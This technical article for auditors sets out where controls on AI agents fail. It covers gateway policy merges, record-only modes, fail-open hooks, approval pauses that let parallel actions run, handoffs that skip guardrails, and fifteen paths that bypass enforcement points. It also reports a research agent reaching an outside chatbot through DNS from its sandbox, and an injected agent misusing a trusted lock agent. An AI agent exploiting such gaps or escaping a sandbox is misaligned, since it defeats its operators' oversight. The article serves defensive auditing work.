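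The repair can weaken coverage long after the outage ends. An engineer facing forty stopped agents at night can quickly restart them by adding a policy that permits any agent to use any tool, and has little reason to remove it once the alarms clear. While that policy remains, it matches every tool request, so the default denial never applies.

When an operator attaches policies to an AWS gateway, an automated analysis looks for logical errors, including a permit that allows every request for some action. One of AWS's examples permits bulk discounts when the order quantity is at least 100 or below 100. But the sample command in AWS's LOG_ONLY documentation creates a policy with the validation mode `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, so a policy author can apparently proceed despite the warnings. An auditor should ask which policies were created that way.

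A reasonable compromise is to refuse calls by default only for tools that pay, delete or publish, where an unchecked call usually does more harm than a blocked one. The operator then needs a correct list of those tools, and the selector that defines the list may also be wrong.

### How agentgateway merges policies

When several policies match, agentgateway takes the whole value of each field from the most specific policy that sets it. For traffic policies, a route is more specific than a gateway, and a single rule within a route is more specific than the whole route.

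Suppose the security team attaches a policy to a gateway, using the `promptGuard` field to reject prompts that contain card numbers or passwords. A product team then attaches a policy to its own model backend, using `promptGuard` to reject profanity. For that backend, agentgateway uses only the profanity check, because `promptGuard` is a single field and the two lists aren't combined. If the product team had set only a different field, both policies would have applied in full.

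The status fields don't show when one policy overrides part of another. In a walkthrough by agentgateway, a parent route's policy adds a header and limits traffic to one request a minute, and a child route's policy adds a different header. Responses include only the child's header, though the parent's rate limit still applies. Both policies have `Accepted` and `Attached` set to true.

If two equally specific policies set the same field, the older one wins. If a security team later adds a stricter policy at the same level as a lax one, the stricter policy therefore has no effect on the fields they share. According to agentgateway, no status condition records the dropped field. Gateway API's *GEP-2648*, a design the project has since declined, did define a "Conflicted" status for a policy that cannot be accepted because another targets the same object.

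A security team can lock some gateway policies with the setting `inheritance: Override`, which stops route policies from replacing their fields. The lock works only for the `traffic` section of a policy. Prompt guards belong to the `backend` section, so the team in the example could not have used the lock.

Software updates can also change the result of a merge. Up to version 1.4, agentgateway ignored every AI field in a separately attached policy if the backend's own definition set any AI field. Version 1.5 merges the two field by field, so an upgrade can switch on a prompt guard that earlier versions ignored. An organisation running both versions may get different coverage from identical policies.

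Authorization rules are an exception to the merge, because agentgateway combines them along a chain of routes instead of replacing them. Every require rule must hold, while an allow rule from any policy in the chain can grant access. In agentgateway's test, the parent route required one header and the child route required another, and only a request with both got through. A team can add its own allow rule but cannot use it to bypass the security team's require rule.

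Other gateways give less protection by default. kgateway's *Policy merging* warns that the owner of a child route can switch off authentication inherited from the parent, using only the permissions such owners normally have. An annotation on the parent route, `ShallowMergePreferParent`, gives the parent's policy precedence. In Envoy Gateway, a traffic policy on a route replaces the gateway's policy entirely unless the route policy's author sets a merge type. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a finding about one gateway holds for another, even where the policies look alike.

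### Requiring every policy to agree

A Kubernetes project for agent traffic proposes a simpler rule. Under Kube Agentic Networking's *Allow AccessPolicy to Target Gateway Objects*, a request must satisfy every access policy on the gateway and then every access policy on the backend, the service behind it. If $G$ and $B$ are those two sets of policies and $r$ is a request, then

$$\text{allowed}(r) \iff \bigwedge_{p \in G} p(r) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{p \in B} p(r)$$

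In the proposal's example, a payment service has one policy of its own and sits behind a gateway that has two. A request goes through only if all three policies allow it. The gateway evaluates older policies first and stops at the first denial, but the order cannot change the outcome.

Under this rule, adding a policy can only shrink the set of allowed requests. The product team in the `promptGuard` example weakened the security team's check by accident when it wrote its own policy, which could not have happened under this rule. The rule therefore suits safety restrictions better than a merge in which the more specific policy wins. That kind of merge suits settings such as timeouts, where local teams often know best.

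The rule doesn't help a service that no policy targets. Taken literally, the formula is true when both sets are empty. An implementation may support only one of the two kinds of target, so an auditor has to check which kind a given product enforces. The proposal defers the problem that two backends behind the same gateway may have tools with the same name, which makes it hard for a gateway policy to select a tool by name.

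### Exclusion lists

If every matching policy must allow an action, a team that needs an exception cannot create one in its own policy. Somebody has to add it to the gateway's policy, usually as an exclusion such as "all agents except these".

Adding a condition to an exclusion makes a policy more permissive, but people easily misread the edit as making it stricter. In an AWS example, a policy permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. An author then adds a condition that limits the exclusion to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old version denied a discount, now gets one.

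When a policy restricts agents, excluding an agent removes a safeguard. If the policy requires approval for payments by all agents except those labeled `tier=sandbox`, any agent given that label skips the approval check. An exclusion can also become unsafe later, for instance when a team connects a sandbox agent to the live payment service without changing its label.

An exclusion is legitimate if the organisation has decided that the agent does not need the policy, so the agent no longer counts among those to be covered. Any other exclusion is a documented coverage gap. An auditor can tell the two apart only if each exclusion has a reason, an owner and an expiry date. Exclusions that accumulate without review are also a familiar problem in firewalls.

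### Policies that match but do not block

A policy can match an agent and take precedence in every merge but still not be enforced, because it is in record-only mode. AgentCore has two such settings, both called `LOG_ONLY`. One applies to a single policy. The other applies to the link between a policy engine and a gateway, and it overrides the first. If the link is in `LOG_ONLY` mode, no policy can block anything at that gateway. By default, neither is in `LOG_ONLY` mode and policies are enforced.

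These settings are easy to misread in an inventory. In AWS's sample listing of policies, a violence filter has the status `ACTIVE` but the enforcement mode `LOG_ONLY`, so a report that counts policies by status would wrongly count it as enforced. Even if every policy's enforcement mode is `ACTIVE`, the policies may not be enforced, because the gateway has its own mode, which is stored elsewhere.

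Moving a `forbid` rule to record-only mode (`LOG_ONLY`) removes a restriction, while moving a `permit` rule there removes a permission, so agents that relied on it stop working. As with missing labels, people will usually notice the lost permission before the lost restriction.

AWS intends the mode for trials, and counts the requests for which a record-only policy would have changed the decision. If this count stays at zero, enforcing the policy won't block current traffic. But the count is also zero if the policy's selector matches nothing. AWS separately counts the requests the policy matched, and an operator should check that this second count is above zero before relying on the first.

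### When the check itself fails

Claude Code's hooks fail open by default. If a `PreToolUse` hook crashes, times out or points to a script that doesn't exist, the tool call continues through the ordinary permission rules instead of being blocked. Oathpost, described earlier, also fails open by default.

Anthropic's remedy is the `onFailure` setting, available from version 2.1.295. When it is set to `"block"`, a failed `PreToolUse` hook blocks the tool call. The setting covers hooks that run a command or send a web request, but not hooks that run in the background. A hook can also run its check by calling a tool on an MCP server. If that server isn't connected, the action proceeds, and Anthropic's documentation lists no `onFailure` field for this kind of hook.

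Exit codes are a common source of mistakes. A program normally signals failure by exiting with code 1, but Claude Code blocks a call only on exit code 2. A policy script that finds a violation but exits with 1 and prints no valid decision does not stop the call unless its author has set `onFailure` to `"block"`. An error notice appears in the transcript, but if the agent is running unattended, nobody may be there to read it.

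On Windows, the default depends on whether Claude Code finds Git Bash, a command-line program that comes with Git for Windows. Without it, some failed hooks block the call even if `onFailure` is not set. The same hooks fail open once someone installs Git Bash and Claude Code finds it. An auditor should look for an explicit `"block"` on every hook that enforces a policy, rather than infer the behaviour from one machine.

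### Approval pauses and stop buttons

Human approval is often the strongest check on an agent, and the person who clicks "reject" expects that nothing has happened yet. In July 2026, Khan tested whether that expectation is correct in six open-source agent frameworks. Each test was a minimal program, with no language model, that recorded when an action took effect. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure.

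All five frameworks that can pause before an action failed the main test. When an agent takes several actions in parallel, the pause stops only the branch that needs approval. Suppose the refund agent tries to issue a refund and, in the same step, email the customer that the money is on its way. The email goes out while the refund waits for a human, who may reject the refund after the customer has read the message.

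| Framework | Parallel action runs during approval pause | Action repeats after resuming | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | yes | no | yes | no |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | yes | no | yes | yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | yes | no | yes | no |
| CrewAI | no pause before actions | not tested | yes | no, but it lands before a late timeout error |
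| LangGraph.js | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the three Python frameworks where Khan tested both interruptible asynchronous tools and tools running on a separate worker thread, cancellation stopped only the asynchronous ones. OpenAI's kit does not let developers attach a timeout to a tool it cannot interrupt, so they learn of the problem before the agent runs.

Khan then ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph to find the limits of the approval problem. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the pause went ahead. None of the 363 actions placed after the approval did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps. An auditor should therefore look for consequential actions that can run in the same step as an approval.

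How often this matters depends on how often models request actions in parallel. Khan connected four models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks chosen because they tend to produce such requests. The unapproved action took effect in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 for GPT-4o, 56 for Llama 3.3 70B, 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for DeepSeek. The action went ahead whenever a model made the parallel request, which is unsurprising because the test workflow placed the action beside the pause rather than after it.

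The rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. Khan looked at 71 batches of requests that included a consequential action on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks by other researchers, and none also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o did combine several consequential actions in 9 of its 52 batches. When Khan gave it tasks that called for two consequential actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. These models are older than the best available in December 2026, so their rates may not apply to newer models, but the framework failures don't depend on the model.

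Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that must release each action before a tool performs it. It holds actions that need approval and keeps blocking any that a human has rejected. It also blocks repeats of actions it has already released and any action from a cancelled run. If a tool cannot reach SoundGate, the tool's wrapper blocks the action. With SoundGate in place, the same 1,200 runs produced no unapproved actions. In a small trial on τ-bench, it released all 20 legitimate changes, adding about a millisecond to each.

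This protection covers only the tools that developers connect to it. The connecting code is 22 lines of Python, but Khan considers the main effort of adoption to be finding every tool in a codebase that can change something outside it.

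## Handoffs and subagents

Connecting every tool to a check is harder when agents can pass work to each other, because the agent that acts may not be the one the operator had in mind. Suppose the invoice agent, which has the label `env=prod`, starts a helper to chase a missing payment. The helper may have its own name, credentials and tools, and it may run on another machine. A policy for `env=prod` doesn't select the helper unless the harness copies the label to it. If the helper runs for forty seconds and exits, a daily inventory of agents would probably miss it too.

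Delegation passes on authority as well as data. *DelegateGuard* (2026) therefore treats starting a new delegate as an operation that a monitor outside the model must approve, like an upload or an email. Agents can also lose the user's limits when they hand off a task. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, describes chains in which agents pass on the goal at every handoff but weaken and then drop the limit that came with it. For example, "Refund this order, but don't contact the customer" might reach the third agent as "refund this order". Toyoda and colleagues found that only some ways of wiring a control into a system allow it to check delegation.

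### Four ways to pass on work

OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes two patterns according to which agent answers the user. In a handoff, a specialist agent takes over the conversation. When one agent calls another as a tool, the calling agent waits for the result and writes the reply itself. Two other arrangements matter for coverage because the second agent runs in a different place in each.

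| Arrangement | Who answers the user | What an auditor should check |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff | The specialist | Whether checks on the first agent also apply to the specialist |
| Agent called as a tool | The calling agent | Whether the specialist's own tool calls pass through a check |
| Subagent in the same harness | Usually the main agent | Whether the harness runs the same checks for both |
| Remote agent | Either | Which policies the other machine or organisation enforces |

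These arrangements can overlap, since a remote agent can also be called as a tool. Whether a check is attached to an agent, a tool or the harness matters more than what the arrangement is called.

### One request through three agents

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, developers can attach automatic checks called guardrails to an agent or a tool. An input guardrail examines the user's request, an output guardrail examines the final answer, and a tool guardrail examines one tool's arguments or results. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* (current in late November 2026) sets out where each runs:

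- An input guardrail checks the request only if its agent is the one that starts the chain.
- An output guardrail works only on the agent whose answer ends the run.
- A tool guardrail covers the function tool it is attached to and no other.

Suppose a shop has a triage agent, a refund agent and a reply agent. Its security team gives all three an input guardrail against fraudulent requests and an output guardrail against leaked card numbers. It also attaches a tool guardrail to `issue_refund` to cap the refund amount. A customer writes that a parcel never arrived.

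| Step | Guardrail that runs |
|---|---|
| The triage agent receives the message | Triage agent's input guardrail |
| The triage agent hands off to the refund agent | None |
| The refund agent reads the request and plans | None |
| The refund agent calls `issue_refund` | The tool guardrail on `issue_refund` |
| The refund agent updates a ledger with a shell command | None |
| The refund agent hands off to the reply agent | None |
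| The reply agent answers the customer | Reply agent's output guardrail |

The team attached six agent-level guardrails, but only two of them ran. Neither of the guardrails on the refund agent ran, even though that agent moves the money. An inventory that counts attachments would still show all three agents as fully covered.

Testing the refund agent by itself would also reveal no problem, because it would be both the first agent and the last, so both its guardrails would fire. Neither fires when somebody places the agent in the middle of a chain, even though its code and settings haven't changed. An auditor should therefore test the chains that run in production. Specialists called as tools should be tested separately, because it isn't obvious how OpenAI's rule about the first agent "in the chain" applies to a specialist working inside another agent's tool call.

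Even the guardrails that do run may run too late. By default, an input guardrail starts at the same time as the model, and OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the model may already have run tools when the guardrail rejects the request. Setting `runInParallel` to false makes the agent wait for the check. An output guardrail can stop a card number from reaching the customer, but it can't stop a refund that the agent has already issued.

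### Tools that accept no guardrail

Tool guardrails apply to function tools, which developers define with the SDK's `tool()` function. Computer control, the shell tool and the file-patching tool don't use the guardrail pipeline, according to a March 2026 copy of OpenAI's documentation. Neither do hosted tools, which run on OpenAI's side. An unofficial April 2026 copy of the Python edition, *Guardrails*, lists web search, file search, the code interpreter, image generation and hosted MCP tools among the hosted tools.

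Tool guardrails don't cover the handoff call either. In a May 2026 edition of the page, OpenAI explained that a handoff looks something like a function to the model, but the SDK runs it through separate code. OpenAI added that `agent.asTool()`, which turns an agent into a tool, does not directly offer a setting for tool guardrails. Arcjet, which sells a competing control, reviewed OpenAI's documentation on 25 September 2026 and still listed hosted tools and handoffs as uncovered.

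A change that looks purely technical can therefore remove a check. If the shop moves `issue_refund` from a function in its own code to a hosted MCP server, the agent can still issue refunds, but the check that caps them no longer runs.

OpenAI advises developers who need a check around every custom tool call not to rely only on agent-level guardrails, and to "put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect." A check attached to `issue_refund` runs no matter which agent calls the function, including agents added later. It doesn't cover a separate refund function that another team wrote for its own agent, so an auditor should search for every function that reaches the payment service.

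A developer can also attach human approval to a tool by setting `needsApproval` on it. A call to that tool then pauses the run, even after a handoff or inside an agent called as a tool. Khan's tests of parallel actions showed that the pause holds back only the call that needs approval.

OpenAI's safety checks differ between products. Codex, the company's coding agent, has an automatic reviewer called Auto-review, but OpenAI says that applications built on the Agents SDK don't inherit it. According to OpenAI, its separate Agents API runs the Codex harness and has its own multi-agent orchestration, whereas the SDK's runner handles handoffs inside the developer's application. An audit entry should therefore name the product and the kind of guardrail, because "We use OpenAI's guardrails" is too vague.

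### Hooks that follow a subagent

Claude Code attaches most of its checks to the harness. When a subagent calls a tool, the harness runs the same `PreToolUse` hooks as in the main conversation, provided those hooks come from settings files, managed policy or plugins. Anthropic says the hook's input includes an `agent_id` and an `agent_type`, so a script can tell which subagent made the call. If the shop's three agents were subagents in Claude Code, one correctly written hook on the payment tool would check payment calls from all three.

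A hook defined in a subagent's own file applies only while that subagent is running. If a team puts a payment check in the file for its `refunds` subagent, the check doesn't run when the main agent calls the same tool, or when a different subagent calls it after `refunds` has finished. A hook defined in a skill (a reusable set of instructions) applies from the time somebody invokes the skill until the session ends. Two sessions with the same files can therefore have different coverage, depending on whether and when somebody invokes the skill.

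Checking the `agent_type` field inside a hook can bring back the selector problem. If a script enforces a limit only when the type is `refunds`, the limit won't apply to a subagent called `refund-helper`, even though the hook runs for both. This gap would not be visible in a log that shows only that the hook fired.

Moving the work to another machine can also drop hooks. Claude Code's cloud sessions don't read the user's local settings file, so a hook saved only there protects subagents on a laptop but not when the same project runs in the cloud. Organisations that host the sessions themselves can put hooks in a managed settings file on the machine image. By default, Claude Code applies that file only if neither Anthropic's servers nor the organisation's device-management system supplies a managed policy, so an auditor who finds the right hook in the image must also check which source is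 in force.

Administrators can use managed settings to apply hooks to everyone, and users can't switch those hooks off from their own settings. A stricter option, `allowManagedHooksOnly`, blocks hooks from users, projects and most plugins. This stops projects from adding untrusted scripts, but it also disables any safety hooks that project teams wrote. To keep those hooks, an organisation would need to copy them into the managed settings before turning the option on.

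In Cloudera's Agent Studio, developers define guardrails for a whole workflow, covering prompts, model outputs and data from tools. Cloudera's *Guardrails in Agent Studio* says these guardrails apply consistently to every execution. A new agent inside the workflow should therefore not need its own guardrails attached, but an agent that the workflow calls on another system might. AWS describes calling a guardrail service from life-cycle events in its Strands Agents SDK, with one event for each checkpoint. The developer writes the code that connects these events to the service, so an auditor should compare a helper agent's connections with those of the agent that starts it.

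*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) compared four widely used frameworks and found that three had no built-in way to confine a compromised agent, while the fourth had a partial one. The paper also presents a commercial product that fills this gap, which is a reason for some caution about its framing of the comparison.

### SEAgent's path patterns

Checking every tool call can still miss a problem that is visible only in the chain of requests between agents. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a smart-home example in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. A user installs a third-party search agent that has no access to the door but has hidden instructions to ask the smart-lock agent to unlock it before each search. The lock agent is trusted and allowed to use `UnlockDoor`, so a policy that checks only the caller and the tool allows the call. Security researchers call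 this a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its authority on behalf of a program that lacks it.

SEAgent, the defence that Ji and colleagues propose, records each user, agent, tool and database as a node in a graph and draws an arrow whenever information passes between them. A policy combines a decision with a path pattern and a condition on the labels. The one that stops the search agent is:

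- Decision: `deny`
- Path: `agent:$A -> * -> tool:$B`
- Condition: `A.integrity=="UNFILTERED" AND B.sensitivity!="LOW"`

The asterisk stands for whatever lies between the two. When the lock agent tries to open the door, SEAgent finds the path from the search agent through the lock agent to `UnlockDoor`. The search agent's label is `UNFILTERED`, meaning nobody has verified it, and the tool's sensitivity is `HIGH`. SEAgent therefore blocks the call and warns the user.

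How much the asterisk covers is less clear. The paper describes the policy as stopping an untrusted agent from reaching sensitive tools directly or through others. But the published algorithm treats the asterisk as one node and compares a pattern only with paths of the same length. Taken literally, it gives these results when only the search agent is untrusted:

| Chain | Nodes | Does the pattern match? |
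|---|---|---|
| search agent → `UnlockDoor` | 2 | no |
| search agent → lock agent → `UnlockDoor` | 3 | yes |
| search agent → planning agent → lock agent → `UnlockDoor` | 4 | no |

SEAgent allows any action that no policy matches, so it would allow actions that a policy was meant to catch but missed. In the working code, the asterisk may well match more paths than it does in the printed algorithm. Anyone adopting a path-based policy should test it on chains of several lengths.

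SEAgent also depends on correct labels. Every agent needs an integrity label and every tool needs five labels, and these labels stay fixed while the system runs. Ji and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model label 80 tools and compared the results with human labels. Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.95 overall but only 0.77 for sensitivity. The model rated a tool that opens web pages as `LOW`, while the human annotators chose `MODERATE` because the tool could lead a user to a phishing site. With the model's label, the condition `B.sensitivity!="LOW"` is false, so the policy never applies. The procedure therefore includes a human review of the model's labels.

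A mismatched attribute name can also stop a policy from matching. One of the paper's printed policies and the labelling model's prompt both use `integrality`, but the policy language defines the attribute as `integrity`. SEAgent blocked the attacks that this policy targets, so the code presumably reconciles the two names, but it might not reconcile a mismatch in an operator's own policy.

People can also choose labels that are too permissive for the sake of convenience. SEAgent wrongly blocked two ordinary test tasks because the agent had read Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest that a real deployment could label the Wikipedia tool `TRUSTED`. That would end the false alarms, but it would also stop the policy from checking any sensitive action that follows reading a Wikipedia page, which anyone can edit. Users can make similar exceptions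 by choosing "Always allow this pattern" in the warning, which adds a permanent rule that takes priority over the general one.

SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, from 39% for an undefended agent to zero. Those attacks use poisoned data. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for attacks in which one agent misuses another, and relied on the smart-lock case. Their multi-agent performance tests left out labelling and policy enforcement, so the results don't show how often SEAgent would block legitimate cooperation between agents.

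### FORGE's policies over dependencies

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, follow the chain by recording events instead of fixed paths. Their system, FORGE, notes each message, tool call and result across all agents, together with the earlier events that may have influenced it. Its policies are if-then rules in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases, which also makes them open to analysis before deployment. Rules can refer to themselves, so a label can travel any distance:

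$$\text{tainted}(e) \iff \text{untrusted}(e) \vee \exists e'\,\big(\text{dependsOn}(e,e') \wedge \text{tainted}(e')\big)$$

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event. If a malicious document prompts an email, the email is therefore tainted no matter how many agents stand between them.

The main multi-agent test used MALADE, a system of five agents that looks for links between drugs and health outcomes. DrugAgent passes questions to FDAHandler, which reads drug labels from a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database. Under the policy, FDAHandler needs a supervisor's approval and must be acting for a user with the `fda-access` role. Each delegation starts a new session, and approval from an earlier session doesn't carry over.

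In 15 runs with GPT-4.1 and no enforcement, the agents made 40 FDA requests without approval, and every run broke the policy. With FORGE, they made no unapproved requests. FORGE blocked 40 attempts, after which FDAHandler asked for approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions. The average run took 67.3 seconds and cost 7.1 cents with FORGE, compared with 59.4 seconds and 5.9 cents without it.

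This is good evidence that the rule enforced the order of events and that approval for one delegation didn't carry over to the next. It is weak evidence about the quality of the approvals. FORGE instructed blocked agents to keep calling the approval tool until it succeeded, so the test didn't check whether a supervisor would refuse a bad request.

In a second case, about privacy, Palumbo and colleagues split a personal assistant into four agents with separate memories. These were a personal agent for the owner and one agent each for the owner's manager, project team and clients. Of the 12 possible directions in which one agent could question another, they allowed 4. When the manager's agent asked whether the owner was free, the personal agent's draft reply mentioned doctor's appointments and stress at work. A language model checking the reply rejected it, and the next draft gave only times.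 Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that private information leaks if the checking model misses a cleverly worded detail.

The four permitted directions also show why an auditor should follow whole chains. The client agent may question the project agent, which may question the personal agent. Together, these permissions give the client agent an indirect route to the personal agent, although it has no permission to query that agent directly. FORGE's rules inspect the replies at both steps, but another deployment's rules might not.

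FORGE's guarantee depends on intercepting every relevant action and keeping an accurate record of events. A missing dependency has the same effect as a missing label. It lets an email past a rule that denies emails influenced by untrusted documents, but under default-deny it blocks an approved FDA request. The FDA rule allows requests from an agent called `FDAHandler`, so renaming the agent would also block its requests rather than exempt it from the policy.

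FORGE treats each model response as depending on every message in the history the model received, because extra dependencies are safer than missing ones. It can still miss events when a function starts several tasks at once and FORGE doesn't monitor each one. FORGE also has to connect to each framework separately. Its current connections include Google's Agent Development Kit, LangChain and two common Python libraries for web requests, but not raw network sockets. A helper agent built with an unsupported framework could act without adding any events to the graph.

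Tracking dependencies also reduces the number of tasks agents complete. On AgentDojo, 14.1% of attacks succeeded against a prompting defence that repeats the user's request. Adding FORGE's data-provenance policy cut that to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. Operators may be tempted to exempt some agents to avoid this loss, and each exemption needs the same review as any other exclusion.

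### Limits that travel with the work

A remote agent is harder to follow because the caller's harness can't record what happens inside it. One answer is to send the limits along with the request. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes the Agentic Principal Chain, which tracks authority from each agent to the next and narrows the permitted scope and budget along the way. If the invoice agent may spend £500 and gives its helper £50, the helper can't pass on £100. The design stopped all 544 data-theft attempts in the InjecAgent benchmark, but it lowered task completion on AgentDojo by 8.6 to 13.9 percentage points. Both benchmarks mainly test a single agent reading poisoned data, so the results are weak evidence about long chains.

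*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes another approach, which sets the limit at the data source. The data's owner sets the maximum that any agent may do with it, and a policy for an individual agent can only reduce that maximum. A team that builds a new helper can't give it more access than the owner allows, whatever labels the helper carries. Restrictions on individual agents still depend on knowing which agent is calling, and the design assumes that an agent can't fake its identity. If a remote service sends all its agents' requests through one shared account, the data owner can't apply a tighter limit to just one of them.

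## Actions that never reach the enforcement point

A policy can select the right agent and the right tool and still check nothing if the action takes a route with no enforcement point. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) cites a case that OpenAI reported in September 2026. One of the company's research agents, confined to a training sandbox, reached an outside chatbot by sending traffic through DNS, the service that turns host names into network addresses. The sandbox's network filter did not cover DNS.

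Finding that gap requires a list of the routes an agent can use and evidence of whether each route has a control, so an audit of labels would have missed it. Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to supply both the list and the evidence.

### Fifteen paths from a decision to an effect

The list started from the routes by which actions take effect in real harnesses, and it ended with 15 paths in nine families.

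| Family | Paths |
|---|---|
| Inside the harness process | A tool that changes only memory; a tool that operates on files or sockets itself |
| Started processes | A shell command or other program that ends with the tool call; a background process that outlives it |
| Network connections | A direct connection to an outside service; a connection to a local helper that acts or passes the request on |
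| Remote tool server | A tool call over HTTP |
| Local tool server | A tool call through a pipe to a child process; a tool call through another local channel, such as a named pipe |
| Nested tool call | A tool whose own code calls a tool server |
| Delegation | Work given to a subagent |
| Deferred execution | A job left with a scheduler, a system service or a container runtime |
| Outside tool dispatch | An effect the harness produces from the model's text without a tool call; a protocol request other than a tool call; a request from a tool server back to the harness |

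Some of these actions differ only in when the work happens. Suppose the refund agent runs a shell script. If the script ends before the tool call returns, the check on that call counts as covering it. But if the script leaves a process running, that process keeps acting after the check is over. The script can also hand a job to the machine's scheduler. A program outside the harness then does the work later, and a search through the harness's child processes won't find it.

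Paths outside tool dispatch are easy to forget because they don't look like tool use. The coding tool Aider reads file edits from the model's reply and applies them. A harness can fetch a document from an MCP server over the same connection that carries tool calls. An MCP server can also send the harness requests for a model's output or for information from the user.

Toyoda and colleagues drew up the list of 15 paths with two AI models, GLM-5.3 and ChatGPT 6.1-Sol. People and models proposed paths independently and then reviewed each other's lists. This is a sensible way to catch omissions, but it doesn't prove that the list is complete. Tools that run on the model provider's machines, such as OpenAI's hosted web search, don't obviously fit any of the 15 paths. An auditor can use the list as a checklist and add to it.

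### Eight placements, three outcomes

guardscope compares eight placements for a control, each based on at least one deployed system:

- no control at all
- a gateway in front of tool servers that agents reach over HTTP
- that gateway, plus a network filter that blocks all direct outgoing connections
- the gateway and filter, with local tool servers also routed through the gateway
- the harness's own permission checks
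- those permission checks plus an HTTP gateway
- a policy engine inside the harness process, which runs when the harness dispatches a tool call
- the operating-system kernel

An action is *checked* if its channel crosses an enforcement point. It is *prevented* if something outside the policy, such as the network filter, blocks its channel. It is *bypassed* if neither happens. For some combinations, the outcome depends on how the operator has connected the system's components.

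The table condenses the results that Toyoda and colleagues derived. "Full gateway" means the gateway with both the network filter and the local tool servers. The three placements that involve the harness have identical results, so they share a column.

| Path | Plain gateway | Full gateway | Harness checks | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call over HTTP | checked | checked | checked | checked |
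| Tool call to a local server (two paths) | bypassed | checked | checked | checked |
| Shell command or other program | bypassed | bypassed | checked | checked |
| Tool that changes only memory | bypassed | bypassed | checked | bypassed |
| Direct network connection | bypassed | prevented | bypassed | checked |
| Subagent | depends | depends | depends | checked |
| Nested tool call; other protocol request | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
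| Effect from the model's text | bypassed | depends | bypassed | checked |
| Direct file or socket operation; local helper; background process; request from a tool server | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Scheduled job | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | depends |
| **Paths always checked** | **1 of 15** | **3 of 15** | **5 of 15** | **13 of 15** |

A plain gateway checks only one path, so an organisation that has bought one and attached the right policy to it may have covered only tool calls over HTTP. Toyoda and colleagues classified products, mostly from documentation, and gateways were the largest group.

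Five paths escape every placement below the kernel: direct file and socket operations, local helpers, background processes, scheduled jobs and requests from tool servers. Adding a plain gateway to harness checks covers none of them, because the combination always checks the same five other paths as the harness alone. The combination does let an investigator compare the harness's record of the session with the request that the gateway received.

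Toyoda and colleagues go further and conclude that combining controls below the kernel adds no coverage. Their own table suggests this is too strong. The network filter prevents direct connections, which harness checks miss, so adding the filter to a harness with permission checks closes a path. In the same table, nested tool calls "depend" on the wiring under a plain gateway but count as bypassed when the operator has both harness checks and a gateway, which is odd because the same gateway is still there. An auditor who finds both controls should trace where the nested calls go.

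Anthropic documents hooks that run before Claude Code's Edit and Write tools, so a harness check can cover those calls. However, guardscope uses Claude Code's tools for reading, writing and editing files as its example of direct file operations, a path it treats as giving harness checks nothing to inspect. That entry fits better where code inside the harness touches files without a separate tool call.

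### How guardscope measures a live system

guardscope can predict coverage from a control's source code, but its main contribution is a test on running systems. The test sends 15 fixed actions through a real harness. They aren't one per path. Seven are tool calls, over HTTP or to a local server. Two are direct network connections, and the other six start processes, write files or read credentials. Together they exercise only four of the 15 paths.

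A test runner replays the same actions every time without a language model, so a difference between two runs comes from the control and not from a model's choices.

1. The runner starts the harness, the control and a kernel sensor called Tracee. The sensor uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel.
2. It attempts one action that the loaded policy must refuse. The run continues only if the control refuses the action and the refusal appears in the control's records.
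3. It replays the 15 actions and collects the control's decision records.
4. It compares those records with what the kernel sensor observed and assigns each action an outcome.

The forbidden action in step 2 catches a control whose container is running but which has not yet loaded its policy. Every action sent in that interval would go unchecked. Requiring the record as well as the refusal also catches a control that blocks actions but has stopped logging. The test takes little enough effort to run at every deployment. It proves only that one enforcement point works for one action, so a system with several enforcement points needs a forbidden action for each.

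In step 4, guardscope checks the control's own records against a kernel sensor. If a gateway reports that it denied a file write but the sensor detected the file change, guardscope reports that the denial did not hold. Without the sensor, guardscope still runs but labels its results self-reported and unverified, a label that would also fit most coverage figures vendors give auditors.

### What the runs found

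Toyoda and colleagues ran all eight placements with the agent harness Pi and repeated the plain-gateway test with a second harness, OpenClaw, which produced the same outcome counts. They used a module from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit for most of the gateway tests and tested agentgateway separately.

The plain gateway checked only the HTTP tool calls. Kernel records confirmed that the network filter stopped both direct connections. Harness checks and a gateway together covered all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any policy evaluation. Someone could truthfully report that this system checks 100% of tool calls, even though more than half the actions in the test went unchecked.

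For the kernel placement, they used ActPlane, a policy engine built on eBPF. It checked seven actions, allowing six and killing a process that the policy forbade. It missed the other eight, including all seven tool calls, because its hooks, the points in the kernel where its code runs, did not cover them. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists hooks for starting programs, opening and changing files, and opening connections. A tool call that travels over an existing pipe or connection may do none of those things on the agent's side, which would explain why ActPlane missed all seven. The eighth miss was a message sent by UDP, a network protocol that doesn't require a connection first. ActPlane's documentation already listed that gap.

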